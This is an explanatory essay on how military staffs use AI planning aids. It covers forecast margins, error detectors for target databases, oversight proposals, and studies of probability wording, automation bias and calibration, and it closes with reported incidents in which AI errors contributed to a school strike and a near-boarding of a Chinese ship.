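For a company marching on a track, the margin would be far less reliable than labeled. The staff could calculate a separate margin for tracks if they had records of enough track marches. With fewer than nine past cases, the method can't give a finite margin at a 90% target. This limit is useful for questions such as how long an enemy will hold a bridge, because it stops the software from showing a range that the data don't support.

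The margins can also help detect change. If conditions were the same as before, there would be less than a 1% chance of three or more misses in the next five marches, so a staff that sees three has good reason to think they have changed, even if tonight's inputs all look normal. Some versions of the method widen the margin after every miss, which brings the long-run share of marches that fall within it back towards 90%. But this correction comes only after several companies have arrived late, which may be too late if an enemy needs to surprise a battalion only once.

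### Limits on where the software is used

Since no detector catches everything, some researchers want to restrict in advance what the software does. Probasco and colleagues propose that commanders ask how clearly the system's tasks are defined, whether its data support its conclusions, and how well people and the machine work together in the given setting. A tool that calculates what a sniper can see from a particular roof has a clear task, and testers can check it. Probasco and colleagues are much more wary of a chatbot sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because officers will use it for jobs that nobody has tested. They also want extra scrutiny for any forecast of what people will do, citing research showing that few tactical or operational models have been properly validated, except those based on physics.

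They add that some uncertainty will remain however much data an army collects. Thousands of tosses can show that a coin is fair, but the next toss is still a guess. An aid that keeps requesting reports about the enemy's next move may therefore lead planners to expect an answer that no report can give.

CSET proposes rules for units to address these concerns. Commanders would set the times, places and conditions for using the software, and operators in lethal roles would have to pass an examination. Units would renew their certification regularly. Each would have an officer responsible for AI, who would record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes, much as the services already record accidents.

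The ICRC's concerns are more about the law. Commanders must decide for themselves whether a target is lawful, and the ICRC doubts that relying on one system's output alone would meet that duty. It recommends giving them time to deliberate and to check the output against another source. It also warns against software that merges several steps, such as identifying a vehicle, judging the threat and choosing a weapon, into one recommendation. The officer can then only accept or reject the whole recommendation, and an error in the first step carries through to the others.

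Minab is a useful test of these proposals. Limiting the system's tasks would have done little, because preparing target lists is one of Maven's intended tasks. Asking how often the data are updated, as Probasco and colleagues recommend, could have exposed the problem. An independent second source could have too. Two programs that read the same target database would both have listed the school as a military site, but a public map or the school's website could have contradicted it.

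### How many warnings a staff can use

Each flag takes time to check, and most flags will be false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a target database has 1,000 entries, of which ten are wrong, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to check each entry. A sensitive detector flags nine of the wrong entries and 10% of the correct ones, while a strict detector flags six of the wrong entries and 1% of the correct ones.

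| Method | Entries to check | Bad entries found | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict detector | 16 | 6 | 5 hours |
| Sensitive detector | 108 | 9 | 36 hours |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 10 | 333 hours |

With the sensitive detector, 11 out of 12 flags are false alarms. It also finds three more bad entries than the strict one, and each takes about ten extra hours. That is too long to spend on a small mistake in fuel records, but well worth it if one of the bad entries is a school.

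Analysts could keep up with the flagged targets even at the pace of a war. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At the same rates, the sensitive detector would flag about 37 a day, which is roughly 12 hours of work that two analysts could share. Real checks may take longer, especially if they need a new satellite picture, but analysts can do much of the work before a campaign begins.

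The same reasoning suggests that different flags should have different effects. A possible civilian building should stop the plan until a named person has checked it. A doubtful march speed needs only a line in the list of assumptions, and a doubt that could not change the plan can stay out of the commander's briefing. If the road works with either 1,500 or 1,800 litres and the staff has already ruled out the detour, the colonel does not need to hear about the difference.

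Analysts also need a way to correct the entry that caused the flag. Otherwise the same warning will reappear with every plan that uses the entry, and officers will have good reason to dismiss it without reading it.

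## What commanders do with probabilities and warnings

A commander can still make the wrong decision after a planning aid flags the right problem. A busy officer may skim past a warning, read "likely" as "nearly certain", or trust a doubtful answer because it is well written. Some of these mistakes depend on how the staff presents its doubts, which is easier to change than a commander's habits.

### Words and numbers

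Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the plan had "a fair chance" of success. They meant about 30%, but Kennedy misunderstood them. To prevent such misunderstandings, the Director of National Intelligence's 2015 directive on analytic standards gives American intelligence agencies an official scale that assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase for likelihood.

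| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the chiefs would have had to write that the invasion was "unlikely" to succeed, and Kennedy would almost certainly not have found that encouraging. But the ranges are too wide for some decisions. Plans with a 57% and a 78% chance of success are both "likely" to succeed, but a commander who needs at least 67%, as at the bridge, should accept only the second.

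Readers also have to know the scale. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser point out in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) that the Defense Intelligence Agency's version has 34 terms to memorise, and that other agencies use similar terms differently. Software could avoid most of this trouble by printing the percentage next to the phrase.

Military plans often avoid stating their chances of success. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". The best available plan can still have a poor chance of working. As Friedman and colleagues point out, President Obama needed to know whether the extra soldiers would improve the odds enough to justify sending them, and McChrystal's report did not address that.

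### How numbers change a decision

Many officials fear that a precise figure looks scientific and will make leaders too willing to act. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 208 students at the US National War College, most of them military officers. The students considered three hypothetical decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some read the chances in words and others as percentages. They rated their support for acting and for waiting to learn more, each from 1 to 7. Another 199 officials, at the Air Force's Air University, considered only a version of the hostage rescue with middling odds.

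| Group | Decision | Change in support for acting with percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three | −0.10 |
| 208 officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 |
| 199 officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | All three | −0.45 |

Among the 199 officials, percentages also raised average support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Contrary to sceptics' fears, the numbers did not make people more eager to act. However, the −0.10 could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes almost entirely from one hypothetical rescue scenario.

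The details of the rescue suggest a reason for the caution. People who saw percentages were told there was a 65% chance the hostages were in the compound and, if they were, an 80% chance of getting them out alive. Multiplying these gives a 52% chance of success. The words "likely" and "very likely" can't be multiplied this way, and together they suggest better odds than 52%.

The words may also have made the mission seem safer. The chance of harming civilians was 35% in one version and "unlikely" in the other. An older review that Friedman and colleagues cite found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, so the two groups may have had quite different missions in mind. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the caution came from thinking harder about risk or from distrust of numbers. Caution is also not always right, since hostages can die while a staff waits for more information.

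Producing numbers seems harder than reading them. In a second experiment, the 208 officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, even after the researchers grouped the percentages to make the comparison fair. The percentage estimates were too extreme, averaging 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for officials who used phrases. Among 1,561 people online, scores were 11% worse with percentages.

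The size of the gap depends on what percentage each phrase stands for, and it is between 6% and 11% for the officials under other reasonable conversions. The gap also came mostly from the weakest forecasters, and the better half of the officials showed no significant difference.

A planning aid could use both results by letting officers choose a phrase and showing the commander a percentage based on the officers' record with that phrase.

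### Likelihood and the evidence behind it

Two officers might each estimate a 50% chance that the enemy holds the bridge, one because two good reports conflict and the other because nobody has looked. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish the likelihood of a claim from analytic confidence, which is how sound a basis the analyst has for judging that likelihood. They argue that confidence depends on how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate.

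The reliability of the evidence was decisive in 2007, when the United States learned that Syria might be building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. CIA director Michael Hayden had no real doubt that the site was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts could not find the other parts of such a programme, such as a fuel reprocessing plant, so he told President Bush that he had only low confidence, which did not mean that he thought the claim unlikely. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy on pre-emptive attacks required an imminent threat. Israel bombed the site later that year, and international inspectors eventually concluded that it had very likely been a reactor.

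If a commander cares only about the average result, a 70% chance based on thin evidence is as useful as one based on good evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the difference still matters ethically, for much the same reason a jury should not convict someone on a stereotype, however sure the jurors feel. This argument applies strongly to a strike on a building but hardly at all to a choice between two roads.

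Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama heard estimates from about 40% to 95% that bin Laden was in the compound in Pakistan. Obama reportedly concluded that the odds were fifty-fifty, but disagreement is not itself evidence for 50%. Estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, weighted equally, average 69%. A leader who needs a 67% chance would approve the raid at 69% but not at 50%. The advisers had seen largely the same circumstantial evidence, so it was worth asking why their estimates differed so much.

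How much an estimate could change helps a commander decide whether to wait. The bridge plan has a 74% chance of success overall, but this combines an 88.5% chance if the enemy doesn't know the company is coming and a 15% chance if it does. Count success as a gain of 1 and failure as a loss of 2. Attacking now then gives an average result of

0.74 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.22

Suppose a scout could find out for certain what the enemy knows, at no cost. The commander would call off the attack if the enemy knew, and go ahead in the other 80% of cases. The average result would rise to

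0.8 × (0.885 − 2 × 0.115) = 0.52

The commander should wait if a scout can report before the deadline. Otherwise, the same 74% would be a reason to attack.

Officers seem able to handle these distinctions. In a survey experiment with 223 national security officials, Friedman and Zeckhauser found that reliability, disagreement and the value of new information each affected decisions separately. A planning aid could therefore show the evidence behind the 74%, the range of the staff's estimates and when the next useful report is due, instead of adding a vague label such as "medium confidence".

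### What users believe about a machine's answers

A language model often gives neither a percentage nor an official phrase, so an officer has to judge from the prose how reliable the answer is, which people do badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to read models' explanations of their answers and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which the participants did not see.

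When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, little better than guessing. The models' confidence contained useful information about their accuracy that their explanations didn't convey.

In experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was right. An officer who wants to stay alert to errors might do better to ask for a short answer and its sources. The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5 and one from the GPT-4o family, but long explanations from newer models may well have the same effect.

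Steyvers and colleagues also had models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not improve, because most participants didn't know the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

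A warning is most useful to someone who can act on it. An officer who learns that the aid is unsure about a road can send a patrol to check it. If nobody can check, the officer may replace the aid's doubtful answer with a worse one.

Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the results. They relied on the model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

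### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for automation bias. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and taken the same test in 2022.

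On the easier pictures, where people could see for themselves that the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful. If the AI was right in about half the trials, the cadets "rejected" nearly nine-tenths of its correct advice. But they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so in many of these trials they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

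The cadets did respond sensibly to information about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. The civilians changed theirs about equally often with either description. This is a good reason to show officers an aid's test record. But the experiment can't show that West Point's training made the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later. The task, identifying one aircraft, was also much simpler than checking a plan.

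More reliable software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A staff that has seen the software produce 200 correct march times in a row has little reason to calculate the next one by hand. Commanders could plant a few errors in the software's output during exercises and record how many the staff catches.

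Ignoring a machine can be just as dangerous. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes a task that people should leave to the machine. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. A person who must approve every output still needs guidance on when to intervene.

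### When accurate confidence still misleads

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a sensible officer may be unable to make the best decisions even with a perfectly calibrated aid. The officer combines the aid's probability with their own judgment of the situation, and calibration does not account for every way the two can interact.

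For example, suppose a staff has records of 200 marches. Before each one, the aid estimated either a 60% or an 80% chance of success, and the officer in charge felt either doubtful or confident. The table shows how many marches succeeded.

| | Aid's estimate: 60% | Aid's estimate: 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Officer doubtful | 4 of 30 (13%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Officer confident | 56 of 70 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
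| All marches | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The aid is perfectly calibrated, and the officers' confidence is also a reasonable guide, since 73% of marches succeeded when the officer was confident and 67% when the officer was doubtful. But when the officer was confident, marches that the aid rated more likely to succeed were actually less likely to. This could happen if an enemy planning an ambush keeps the road quiet, which raises both the officer's confidence and the aid's estimate.

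Suppose a commander needs at least a 67% chance of success to march. The best policy is to march when the commander is confident and the aid's estimate is 60%, but not when the commander is equally confident and the estimate is 80%. No reasonable commander would guess this, because someone who trusts the plan at 60% will naturally trust it more at 80%, and will march into the ambushes.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that the aid's confidence should be aligned with the user's. If b is the aid's estimate and h is the officer's confidence, alignment means that

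P(success | b, h) ≤ P(success | b′, h′) whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′

Under perfect alignment, the chance of success never falls when either estimate rises and the other does not fall. A proof shows that perfect alignment always allows a sensible officer to follow the best policy, and that small departures from it can cause only small losses.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the aid separately for each level of the officer's confidence. The officer would first enter "doubtful" or "confident", and the aid would report the success rate from the matching cell of the table. A confident officer who previously saw 80% would now see 60%, and could safely follow the simple rule of marching only above 67%.

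*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* describes a later test in which people guessed the colour of a card from a partly hidden pile with help from an AI. The 2025 experiment varied how closely the AI's confidence aligned with the players' own, and closer alignment went with better decisions. A follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), shows that perfect alignment can also speed up learning the best policy.

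The main obstacle for an army is getting enough data, because four cells need more records than one, and an officer who is confident about everything would need a separate table. The method also fails if officers see the aid's figure before forming a judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines how people's confidence in their own decisions can move towards the confidence an AI displays. An officer who has already seen "80%" may report feeling confident for that reason alone, in which case the aid would be correcting its estimate with confidence that its own figure produced.

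### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report claimed it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

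Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN article in which four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked into how the analyst had produced the report only at that point, and they called off the operation, whereas nobody caught the error at Minab in time.

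One source said that the report "almost started a war", but nobody can know how China would have responded. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and what prompted officials to look again.

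It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the chatbot expressed any doubt, and the right fix depends on the answer. If it stated the claim as fact, a better-calibrated model might have prevented the mistake. If it wrote that the cargo "could be" nuclear components and that wording disappeared when the analyst had AI rewrite the findings, better calibration would not have helped. The staff would have needed a report format that kept the original likelihood, and the evidence for it, through every rewrite. If the wording stayed in the report and officers overlooked it, the remedy would be training or a more prominent warning.

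Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Officers usually have good reason to trust that format because they expect a trained analyst to have weighed the sources. Here it hid that the central claim came from a chatbot. Schuler also relays CNN's finding that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. A useful standard would require a second analyst to check any such claim against the original documents before aircraft take off.
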